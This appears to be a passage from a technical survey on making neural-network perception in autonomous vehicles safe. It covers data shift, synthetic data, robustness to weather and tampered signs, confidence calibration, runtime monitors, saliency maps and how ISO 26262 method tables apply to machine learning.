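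Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, applied a related idea to road-test logs. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, trained a network to compress each recorded scenario into 64 numbers. A second network, a classifier, then had to guess which of two datasets a scenario came from. If the datasets are alike, it can only guess, and its accuracy $a$ stays near 50%. Higher accuracy gives a lower bound on the difference between them:

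$$D \geq 2\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

$D$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

The driving software stayed the same throughout, so any difference came mainly from the surroundings. The measured difference was 0.06 to 0.07 between weeks in the same region and 0.30 to 0.33 between regions in the same week. The method also located some of the changes between weeks, including more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in and temporary changes to the road.

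Lu and colleagues then reweighted the first week's data to match two later periods, as a team would to correct for rain, but using conditions the network had found. The corrected rates of uncomfortable driving were within 1% of the true rates. This is good evidence that reweighting works for a mild change, but discomfort is much more common than a crash. The search was also sensitive to the size of the representation. With 10 numbers instead of 64, it found fragmented regions, and with 128 it found none.

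Reweighting also requires the old data to contain every kind of scene found in the new data, as Lu and colleagues state in their assumptions, because no weight can make up for a missing scene. The logs describe movements and road layout rather than camera images, so a scratched lens or a van of unfamiliar shape might not show up in them. An autoencoder processes the images themselves, but it is trained on those the team already has. If these contain no electric scooters, it may place a scooter rider among the pedestrians, and the team would then have no gap to notice.

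### Collecting rare cases on purpose

Test fleets record far more than anyone can label, so collecting rare cases is partly a search problem. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University had people check 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets for 90 rare categories, including wheelchairs, animals and fire engines. The search took eight months and over 7,000 hours of work. Thirty of the categories each appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some in fewer than 50.

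Even large datasets lack many of these categories. In nuScenes, a widely used dataset from Boston and Singapore, Embacher and colleagues found 56 of the 90 categories in about 80,000 images from the front and rear cameras. Searching by text worked better than searching by example image, but they still call the results unsatisfactory. If developers use the same search tool for their training and test data, the scenes it misses will be absent from both, so the test will not reveal the gap.

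Training on rare scenes helps once they have been found. In *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, Tsujimoto (2025) used a vision-language model to find images with bicycles and motorcycles, then trained a lidar-based detector on the matching scenes. The table compares this with training on the same amount of randomly selected data, using average precision for each class and mAP for all ten classes.

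| Training data | Bicycles | Motorcycles | Pedestrians | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the dataset, random | 7.5 | 31.1 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| 10% random and 10% targeted | 11.2 | 34.6 | 72.9 | 44.7 |
| The full dataset | 37.4 | 55.3 | 83.6 | 56.3 |

Targeted selection added 3.7 points for bicycles, while labelling the full dataset added 29.9. A team with a limited labelling budget should therefore choose its scenes carefully, but labelling more data helps far more. With targeted selection, the score for buses also fell from 59.7 to 58.1. This may be chance, or it may be the kind of bias that Abrecht and colleagues warn about when developers add data for one group.

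Bicycles and motorcycles were also classes chosen in advance. When Tsujimoto selected unusual objects in general, the bicycle score rose only from 7.5 to 7.8 and the overall score to 44.0. Targeted collection helps much less with rare cases that engineers have not thought of than with those they can already name.

### Synthetic images and the test of realism

A simulator or image generator can produce labelled rare scenes on demand, but *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out a flaw in how the benefit is usually measured. Earlier studies typically trained one detector on synthetic images and then real ones, and compared it with another trained only on the real images, for half as long. Doubling the training time on real images alone raised the score from 34.5 to 38.4 mAP. Five earlier methods that used synthetic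 data scored between 35.4 and 38.1 with the same doubled training time, so none beat real data alone.

Zeng and colleagues did better by inserting 3D models of objects into real videos. With only 420 edited samples added to 28,130 real ones, their detector scored 38.7, just 0.3 points higher than with real data alone. The gain was 1.6 points with the shorter training.

The gains can be larger for rare objects. *SynthDrive* (2025) reports that 20% additional synthetic data improved overall detection by 2.1% and motorcycle detection by 4.0%. In *M4World* (2026), generated clips of trucks hauling trees helped a detector find more such trucks, with little change in its ordinary performance. The test set contained only 99 labelled boxes of these trucks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

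Too much synthetic data can worsen results. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026) reports that results on Chinese rural roads were best with half as many synthetic images as real ones, and worse when the synthetic share was too high. The same paper cites an experiment in which the best mix had four synthetic images for every real one. Each team apparently has to find the right ratio for its own data.

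Synthetic images can also reduce a mismatch between places. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, trained a detector on Singapore data and tested it in Boston, where it scored 10.2 mAP. They then used unlabelled Boston videos as a guide to generate images that looked like Boston but kept the road layouts and objects of the Singapore recordings. Training first on these images raised the score to 13.1. A detector trained on real data from both cities scored 16.5, but it had more than twice as many real samples. Two of the five other generators tested made detection slightly worse than using no generated images.

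Lim and colleagues made synthetic training images from a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of two districts in South Korea, and used a generator to make the images look like photographs. The detector DETR3D scored 45.5 when trained on the synthetic images alone, compared with 40.0 for real images from elsewhere and 48.8 for real images from the districts. Combining the synthetic images with the real ones from elsewhere raised the score to 51.0, although this combined set was about four times as large as the real set from the districts. A second detector, PETR, did slightly worse with synthetic images alone (49.1) than with real images from elsewhere (50.6). The generator was trained on labelled recordings from the same two districts, so the experiment doesn't show that a manufacturer could skip collecting data there.

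In the same study, Lim and colleagues tested realism by running detectors trained on real images on synthetic copies of real scenes. If the copies were realistic enough, the scores would be about the same. The FCOS3D detector scored 52.2 on the real images, 32.0 on the generated copies and 24.8 on the raw simulator images. Part of the gap arose because vehicles in the copies were slightly out of place.

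Yet the generated images were quite good for training. When trained only on them and tested on real images, FCOS3D reached 90% of its usual score. Synthetic data therefore seem safer for training than for testing, since a test on real images can reveal the effects of flawed training images. Nothing else in the process corrects a wrong score caused by flawed test images. A team that tested FCOS3D only on generated images would have reported about 61% of its real score, and with other images the score could overstate performance, which would be dangerous.

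Willers and colleagues also warn that synthetic images can look realistic to people and still differ from real data in ways that affect a network. The problem is worst for rare scenes, where teams most want synthetic tests but have the fewest real images for comparison. According to *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), there are still no standard procedures for measuring how realistic synthetic data are, how well they cover rare cases, or whether they make driving safer.

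### Monitoring, retraining and replacing the network

No dataset can include vehicles that have not been designed yet. Changes after release therefore call for continuous updating, in which vehicles send in novel data and receive a retrained network over the air or in a workshop.

The loop depends on detecting new situations. If a network confidently mistakes a scooter rider for a pedestrian, its output does not show that the recording is worth sending, and methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs have limits. Some vehicles must also encounter a new situation before anyone can collect data on it. In the meantime, the manufacturer can narrow the ODD if vehicles can recognise the conditions they must now avoid.

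How often a network needs updating depends on what is changing. Abrecht and colleagues mention seasons, ageing sensors, fashion and new technology, which change at very different speeds. Lu and colleagues measured small differences from week to week, which suggests that a network need not become outdated within a month, but we can infer little from this about a car that stays on the road for ten years.

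Developers already use a similar loop when they expand to new places. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), they collect human driving data in each new city and fine-tune the system on it, which is slow and expensive. A possible shortcut is to let the network adapt while the car is driving. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, this recovered 10% to 36% of the lost path accuracy in Singapore and reversed 8% to 45% of the increase in collisions. Most of the loss remained, and a network that changes on the road is no longer exactly the one engineers validated.

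Retraining can also make a network worse at things it used to do well. Suppose an update to the stop-sign network cuts its miss rate in heavy rain from 10% to 6% but raises it in clear weather from 1% to 1.2%. On roads with heavy rain 15% of the time, the overall miss rate falls from 2.35% to 1.92%, even though the car now misses a fifth more signs in clear weather. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) studies this kind of forgetting in fine-tuned driving models, using a test set of 1,000 uncommon and difficult scenes. To catch such losses, a team has to compare versions separately in each condition, which again requires enough test data for each.

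Abrecht and colleagues note that repeated testing on the same test set leaks information about it to developers, even if they never see the images, and can make the measured performance unreliable. A manufacturer that releases several updates a year therefore needs a steady supply of new test images, including images of rare situations, which are the most expensive to find.

The manufacturer also has to revisit the safety argument for every update. The ODD description and labelling rules may still apply to the new version, but the test results and error analysis come from the old network. The manufacturer has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies and how much testing to repeat, while the existing fleet keeps driving with the weakness the update is meant to fix.

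## How well do the measures against brittleness, unreliable confidence and opacity work?

A network can fail on a scene that its training data cover well, so better data and regular updates cannot remove every weakness. Brittleness, unreliable confidence and opacity are weaknesses of the network itself.

Abrecht and colleagues illustrate brittleness with a picture of a monkey in which a network detected a person after someone pasted a guitar over it. On the road, the change may come from fog, sensor noise, small differences between consecutive video frames, or someone tampering with a sign. Engineers test for these in different ways, and a measure that helps against one may not help against another.

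### Fog, noise and blur

In a corruption test, engineers add an artificial disturbance to labelled images and compare the network's scores with and without it. The scene stays the same, so any difference in the scores is due to the disturbance. Images of real clear streets and real foggy ones can differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the fog.

*RESBev* (2026) studies networks that combine six camera images into a view from above. It uses seven disturbances, each at three strengths. Noise means random values with a standard deviation of 10%, 20% or 30% of the image's brightness range, and a camera crash turns some of the six images black. Such exact definitions make the test repeatable but narrow what it measures. Snow in this test consists of random flakes and lower contrast, whereas real snow also covers signs and lane markings.

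Current models still lose a good deal of accuracy in these tests. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 open models that answer questions about videos. On driving videos, they lost an average of 9.5 percentage points with simulated snow, 8.9 with rain, 8.7 with fog and 6.4 with darkness. Detectors can lose more in real conditions. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear days, and the largest loss in any condition was 62.9%, at night. The weakest detector, DETR, kept an average of 69% of its clear-weather score across fog, rain, snow and night.

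The obvious countermeasure is to train on disturbed data. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) did this for lidar detectors. Under corruption, the average precision for cars rose from 61.0 to 64.4 with one detector and from 62.2 to 67.1 with another. Results improved in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, detector and object class. The exception was a detector that already found hardly any pedestrians under corruption, and its score for them fell from 4.2 to 3.9.

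Engineers can also repair damaged sensor data before it reaches the detector, which stays unchanged. In *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026), a camera repair module raised one detector's score by 20.1 points in snow, 19.7 in rain and 16.2 in fog. A version that repaired both camera and lidar data gained only 3.4 points averaged over all the disturbances in the benchmark, although this was the best average for that detector. Because repair helped much less outside bad weather, a safety case needs results for the specific conditions in the car's ODD, which might include rain but no snow, rather than only the overall average or the weather results.

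### Detections that come and go

A network may detect a stop sign in one video frame, miss it in the next and detect it again in the third. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition on vehicle hardware, points out that tests on separate still images cannot reveal this flicker. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of mean average precision (mAP) and proposes a stability index, which measures how steady the detector's confidence and its estimates of an object's position, size and heading remain over time.

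*OMR* (2024) classifies lane-marking detection across each pair of neighbouring frames as stable if the network finds the lane in both frames, flickering if it finds it in only one, and missing if it finds it in neither. The same scheme can show why the timing of misses matters for stop signs. Suppose two networks each miss a sign in 30 of 300 frames (10%). Network A's misses are all isolated, while network B misses 30 frames in a row.

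| | Flickering pairs | Missing pairs | Longest gap at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60 of 299 (20%) | 0 | 1 frame, or 0.5 m at 50 km/h |
| Network B | 2 of 299 (0.7%) | 29 of 299 (9.7%) | 30 frames, or 14 m at 50 km/h |

Network B is more dangerous but has a much lower flicker rate, so a team that set a limit on flicker alone would choose the wrong network.

Short gaps in detection are fairly easy to bridge. Willers and colleagues note that a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, can compensate for a single missed frame because pedestrians do not vanish within milliseconds. The sign-recognition system in *Beyond Benchmarks* smooths its labels over time, and the evaluation scores the smoothed labels because the vehicle would use them. However, a system that waits for the same label in several frames reacts later to a sign that has just come into view. A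 system can also score high on consistency while being consistently wrong, so the consistency score needs an accuracy score beside it.

Detectors can also be trained for stability. Wang and colleagues penalise a detector when its descriptions of the same object differ between moments, and report that this makes its detections steadier.

### Tampered signs and guaranteed limits

Defences against deliberate manipulation start from a threat model, a description of what an attacker could plausibly do. Researchers often assume that the attacker can slightly alter every pixel of an image. Willers and colleagues consider this improbable for cars, because the attacker would need access to the image data inside the vehicle. Altering the surroundings, for instance with a sticker on a sign, requires no such access and can affect every car that passes.

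The most widely accepted defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that the threat model allows:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta;\, x_i + \delta,\, y_i)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to image $x_i$, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, and $\ell$ is the loss for one image. At every step, an algorithm searches for the change that increases the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. Engineers can replace the limit on pixel changes with a different threat model, such as rotations or stickers. The search may miss the worst change, so good results do not rule out a worse one.

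Willers and colleagues list three earlier defences that looked effective until other researchers found ways around them, including one that compressed images before the network processed them. Adversarial training has lasted better, but its results are modest. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes the accuracy it achieves under attack as limited. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a network trained for robustness classified 94.2% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 69.4% when an attacker could change each pixel value by 4 steps out of 255, and to 48.3% with 8 steps. The images were tiny photographs in ten classes, and classifying them is much easier than finding a sign in a street scene.

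Formal robustness bounds offer a guarantee instead of searching for input changes that alter the answer. The simplest kind calculates the range of values each neuron can take. If a neuron computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The calculation uses each layer's ranges to find the next layer's. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change to the input can alter the answer.

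The ranges tend to widen with every layer, so for a large network they may become too wide to prove anything. Willers and colleagues describe a tighter method that builds the bound into training, but it makes training take much longer. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports that formal verification is still hard to scale to production models, and that the properties that matter are hard to express formally. A proof about small pixel changes does not cover thick fog or a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The bound is therefore solid evidence about small pixel changes only, and a safety case has to limit its claim to those.

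Measures outside the network, such as a map of junctions where vehicles must stop, may help more against physical tampering. Engineers can also add a second network to detect attacks, but Willers and colleagues warn that an attacker could target that network too.

### What robust training costs

Adversarial training often makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations. Tsipras and colleagues showed that robustness and accuracy conflict in principle for some kinds of data. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the conflict to patterns that help to predict the label but that tiny changes to the image can destroy. For example, a network might recognise stop signs partly by a faint texture in the paint. Adversarial training teaches it to ignore the texture, so it loses whatever accuracy the texture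 gave it.

How much ordinary accuracy is lost depends on the method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) measured the loss in networks that identify where a street photograph was taken. After three passes through the training data, plain adversarial training had lowered one network's ordinary accuracy by 9.5 points, and a newer method had lowered it by 2.2. The newer method eventually reached 47.3% accuracy under attack while losing 4.6 points of ordinary accuracy. Plain training reached at most 21.7% under attack when the loss was limited to 10 points, and it overtook the newer method only after losing more than 14.

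The value of such a trade depends on how common attacks are. Suppose robust training raises the miss rate for normal stop signs from 1% to 2% and lowers it for tampered signs from 90% to 50%. Total misses fall only if more than about 2.4% of all signs have been tampered with. On most roads the share must be far smaller, so the car would miss more signs after robust training. The training could still be justified if the misses it prevents are more dangerous, for instance because attackers choose the most dangerous junctions, but the team would have to make that argument explicitly.

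Robust training can also worsen some kinds of brittleness while reducing others. Abrecht and colleagues note that adversarial training may reduce resistance to some natural disturbances. A team that uses it against tampered signs therefore has to repeat its tests for fog, noise and blur.

Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack do not always conflict. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, adding more unaltered images to the training mix raised ordinary accuracy on both networks tested. Accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 48.3% to 46.6% on the larger network but rose from 43.5% to 44.9% on the smaller one.

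### Measuring whether confidence is reliable

Since no training method removes all errors, the vehicle needs to know which predictions to doubt. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the network is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort test predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

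$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence, and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share of them that are correct. An ECE of 0 means that $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ are equal in every bin.

Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, 800 with a confidence of 0.95 and 200 with a confidence of 0.70, and 90% of each group are correct. With one bin for each group, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.20, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. With a single bin, the average confidence is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, which equals the accuracy, so the ECE is 0. The network is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and these errors cancel out in the single bin.

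Willers and colleagues say that a main drawback of the measure is its dependence on the number of bins. They also mention the maximum calibration error, which reports only the largest gap, 0.20 in the two-bin example. With this measure, a large bin can't hide a small, badly calibrated one, but the result still depends on the bins. A safety requirement such as "ECE below 0.05" means little unless it also specifies the bins, the test data and the conditions.

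A more serious gap for detectors is that the ECE leaves out missed objects, which have no box and so no confidence value. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, cite an experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues tested a detector on driving images unlike its training data. It missed 58% of the objects, while only 13% of the boxes it reported were wrong. Perfect calibration of those boxes would not address the larger problem of missed objects. Mahin and colleagues found that YOLO detectors had the lowest calibration error of those they tested, but this result covers only the objects the detectors found.

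### Getting better confidence values

Standard neural networks tend to be overconfident. Willers and colleagues cite a proof that many of them can report arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from the training data. This is partly because a classifier divides 100% confidence among the classes it was trained on. A network trained only on cars, cyclists and pedestrians has to classify a horse as one of them or as background.

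Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. The network's last layer produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class, and engineers divide all the scores by a constant $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If "stop sign" has a score of 3 and "no stop sign" has 0, the probability of a stop sign is 95% at $T = 1$ and 82% at $T = 2$. Engineers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled images. The method takes little compute and never changes which class ranks first. But the same $T$ applies to every image, and a value that suits clear days may be wrong in fog.

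Recalibration can work in fog if engineers test for it. According to Taylor and colleagues, Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence score with an accuracy measured on labelled data while keeping the scores in order. On images with artificial fog, it reduced calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, using a measure that also accounts for the position of the detector's bounding box. The fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

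Other methods try to estimate the network's uncertainty. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, and differences between their answers indicate uncertainty. Dropout sampling runs one network several times on the same image, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and uses the spread of the answers as the measure of uncertainty. Both methods need several times as much computation, and computing power is limited in a car. Networks trained on the same data can also have the same weaknesses and give the same wrong answer. Abrecht and colleagues add that a network's uncertainty estimate is itself a prediction, so it has the same problems on unfamiliar data as any other prediction.

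Conformal prediction replaces trust in the network's confidence with a check on labelled images. In the version that Taylor and colleagues use, engineers pick the highest confidence threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration images, $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the average share of objects missed in them, and $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the team will accept. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, the measured share may be at most 19.2%. The expected share of misses on a new image is then at most 20%, however badly calibrated the detector is.

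Conformal ranges can be much more reliable than the alternatives. Taylor and colleagues quote an experiment by Timans and colleagues in which ranges were meant to contain 90% of the true box positions. Conformal ranges contained 88%, and those from an ensemble contained 21%. But the experiment covered only objects the detector had found, and every conformal guarantee assumes that the new image could just as well have been one of the calibration images. Changes in weather or light break this assumption. Taylor and colleagues calibrated a detector on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects, and at night it missed 28% to 36%.

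Separate night-time thresholds brought the misses back to 20%, but the detector then raised between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, more than any planner could brake for. The method meets its guaranteed limit on misses by reporting almost anything that might be an object, which shows how poorly the detector works at night. On a smaller dataset of fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. The car also has to select the right threshold for the conditions, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

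Taylor and colleagues are developing a rule for deciding which detections to keep. Engineers first set $\lambda$, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. The system then keeps a detection if its probability of being real is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 10% when $\lambda = 9$. The rule is sensible, but it needs calibrated probabilities, and the team has not yet added a guarantee on misses.

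### Monitoring the network while the car drives

A runtime monitor checks the network in operation and triggers a response if something looks wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors by what they detect. Some check whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD, usually with fixed rules and extra sensors such as a rain sensor or satellite positioning. Others look for images unlike the training data, or for signs that the network has made an error.

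*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that detect unfamiliar images. A large image model, trained on general data, turns each camera image into several hundred numbers. A second model learns which combinations of numbers are common in the training data. An image with a rare combination counts as unfamiliar. The team sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass and the other 5% raise a false alarm.

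At this setting, the best combination flagged 84% of images with unexpected obstacles on the road. It flagged all images with artificial raindrops on the lens but only about 65% of images of real rain, so a test with artificial rain alone would have overstated how well it detects rain. Older methods that rely on the perception network's own outputs did far worse. One flagged only 1% to 3% of unfamiliar images, a lower rate than the 5% it flagged among familiar images.

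However, a network may handle a new kind of van correctly and still miss an ordinary pedestrian, so detecting unfamiliar images is not the same as detecting wrong predictions. Keser and colleagues used their monitor to filter images of Indian roads for a network trained on European city streets. Discarding the 75% of images least like the training data raised the network's score from 43.6 to 49.4 out of 100. The filter did remove difficult images, but a car using it would have lost three-quarters of its camera input for a gain of under six points.

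*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) shows the same thing for missed people. A standard detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. After monitors for unfamiliar images removed the photographs they flagged as unsafe, the detector still found only about 65% of the people in the rest. A monitor trained on the detector's mistakes raised the figure to 84.5%, with false alarms set at 5%. On photographs with rain, snow or fog, the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor needs a second large network, and nobody has yet measured whether it would run fast enough in a car.

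Results on driving data are less encouraging. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests a monitor for a lidar detector on recordings from Boston and Singapore. The monitor uses values from the detector's layers over several frames to predict whether the detector has missed a road user within 50 metres ahead. The detector did so in 918 of 6,019 test frames. To catch 80% of those frames, the monitor also had to raise false alarms in 50% of the others. Only about 22% of its alarms would then be correct, compared with 15% if alarms were raised at random. To catch 95%, it would have to raise an alarm in almost four-fifths of all frames.

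The detector's own confidence was a misleading guide to whether it had missed an object. Frames with a missed object tended to contain many other objects, so the highest confidence in the frame was usually high. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that their monitor can support other evidence but should not raise alarms alone.

Yang and Wang report much better numbers for a monitor built from an explicit rule. Under this rule, the detector must give any pedestrian within 30 metres a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult simulated scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule in 31, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. In one of these, a low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared. It raised no false alarms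 in 100 normal scenes, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

| Monitor | Tested on | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keser and colleagues | Real road obstacles | 84% of unfamiliar images | 5% of familiar images |
| Keser and colleagues | Real rain | About 65% of rainy images | 5% of familiar images |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Real lidar recordings | 80% of frames with a missed object | 50% of other frames |
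| Yatbaz and colleagues | Real lidar recordings | 95% of frames with a missed object | 76% of other frames |
| Yang and Wang | Simulated pedestrians | 29 of 31 failures | 0 of 100 normal scenes |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector broke the same rule that the monitor enforces, which favours the monitor. The rule also works best for a pedestrian the detector has already found, since the monitor can't track someone the detector never reports. In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose another rule to forbid this, but it depends on what the object really is, and a car on the road doesn't have that information.

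After a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle can make a controlled stop, switch to a backup system, or slow down, leave a larger gap and alert the driver. Each response has its own risks. For example, braking sharply on a motorway because of a false alarm can cause a crash. Waiting for several suspicious frames reduces false alarms but delays the response. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this trade-off mathematically for software that predicts how other road users will move.

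Mild responses therefore suit unreliable monitors better. A car might slow down slightly on a doubtful signal and stop only when a second sensor or an ODD rule also indicates a problem. But even judging how badly an image has deteriorated is difficult. In *DRIVE-C* (2026), a model's estimates of degradation in driving images tracked the true severity well for underexposure and motion blur but hardly at all for sensor noise, poor focus or snow.

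### Looking inside the network

Opacity makes this harder because it leaves engineers with little besides statistical tests. The most common remedy is a saliency map, which colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to a prediction. If a network has learned to recognise stop signs partly from the hedges behind them, the map should highlight the hedges. The team can then add images of signs without hedges and test again.

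*Synset Signset Germany* (2025) calculates what share of the positive contributions in such maps falls on the traffic sign instead of the background. Its images of German signs are synthetic, so the exact outline of each sign is known. As motion blur increased, both this share and the network's performance fell. A safety case could cite a high share as evidence that a network relies on signs rather than their surroundings, which an accuracy score cannot show.

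Even a correct map shows only where the network found its evidence, not how it interpreted that evidence. All the contributions could fall on the sign while the network relies on the bolts that hold it to the post. Each map also describes a single image, so it doesn't show how the network will handle the next one.

The map may also be wrong, because the calculation that produces it simplifies the network. A map that highlights the sign looks convincing whether or not the network used those pixels. Engineers can test the map by blanking out the highlighted parts of the image. If the prediction stays the same, the map was misleading. If it changes, the map may be right, or the holes themselves may have disrupted the network's processing. Comparing the result with random holes of the same size helps to distinguish these explanations. A safety case that relies on a map needs to include such tests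 in its evidence.

A network with interpretable outputs gives attributes along with its answer, such as "red", "eight-sided" and "reads STOP". If it identifies a stop sign but also outputs "round", the vehicle can treat the result as suspect. This check is easy to understand and can run while the car drives. But the same network produces the attributes and the answer, so one bad image can make both wrong. The attributes also need their own labelled test data and measured error rates.

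Some methods use a network's inner workings without explaining them. The monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues does better than the detector's confidence because it uses values from inside the network's layers. The evidence for it is still a set of test results, so it doesn't make the network less opaque. Yang and Wang's monitor reports which safety rule the system broke, when and by how much. An engineer can then see what went wrong in terms the safety case already uses, and which frames to examine with a saliency map. Explanation methods used this way help engineers find and correct errors, but the claim that the corrected network is safe enough still rests on tests.

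## What do the safety standards require of such a mapping?

A concern-to-mitigation table shows what a team might do about brittleness or unreliable confidence, but not how much of it a particular car needs. For ordinary software, safety standards specify much of this in their own tables. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, lists development methods and grades them by integrity level, and ISO 26262 does the same for road vehicles. McDermid (2020) describes ISO 26262 as a derivative of IEC 61508 in which the car industry documented "accepted good practice", some of it borrowed from other fields.

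### Reading a method table

A team using ISO 26262 first works out the function's integrity level. It rates the severity of a possible accident from S1 to S3, the exposure to the situation from E1 to E4, and the difficulty of controlling it from C1 to C3. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, reproduces the standard's lookup table, in which the level depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums are labelled QM, for quality management, and require no special safety methods. A missed stop sign rated S3, E4 and C3 would put the function at level D.

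The team then looks up the methods for that level in Part 6 of the standard, which covers software. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reprint one of its tables, on handling errors in the software architecture:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
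| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

A double plus means "highly recommended", a single plus means "recommended", and an "o" means that the standard makes no recommendation for or against the method. For example, one row covers independent parallel redundancy, in which different pieces of software do the same job side by side. An assessor has no reason to ask about it for a function at level A or B, but might ask why it is missing at level C. At level D, the assessor will expect two dissimilar programs or a very good reason for using only one.

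A row in the Bosch table starts from a concern and lists measures without grading them, whereas an ISO 26262 row starts from a method and grades it, with only the table's title to hint at the problem the method solves. Neither kind of row includes a figure for how many errors a method prevents.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that ISO 26262 needs no such figure because it rests on the principle that the remaining risk from software failure is acceptable if people develop the software with adequate rigour. This principle is plausible for hand-written code, where faults are mostly human mistakes that reviews, simple designs and tests catch. It is much less plausible for a neural network, which can miss a stop sign even if nobody made a mistake in building it.

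### How many of the methods carry over

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki counted 75 techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to single software units. They assumed that developers use machine learning only inside such units and connect the units with ordinary code, then sorted the 34 techniques by whether they still apply when a unit uses machine learning. About 40% (some 14 techniques) don't apply at all because they concern program code, such as a rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

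Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, colleagues go through a program step by step, which nobody can do with millions of parameters. Most of the techniques that apply unchanged, such as testing at the limits of the permitted input, treat the component as a black box. Fault injection also applies, since engineers can break a network's connections or change its parameters at random and observe the effect. However, the highly recommended techniques that apply unchanged are mostly at the lower integrity levels, which cover the lower risks.

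A year later, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in the same edition of the standard. The extra eight are probably the coding guidelines, because without that category their counts match the earlier ones exactly, both for single units and for the architecture. This time they calculated how much of the standard's checking survives two obstacles. One is the lack of a specification, and the other is an implementation that people cannot interpret. For each integrity level $a$, the surviving share is

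$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

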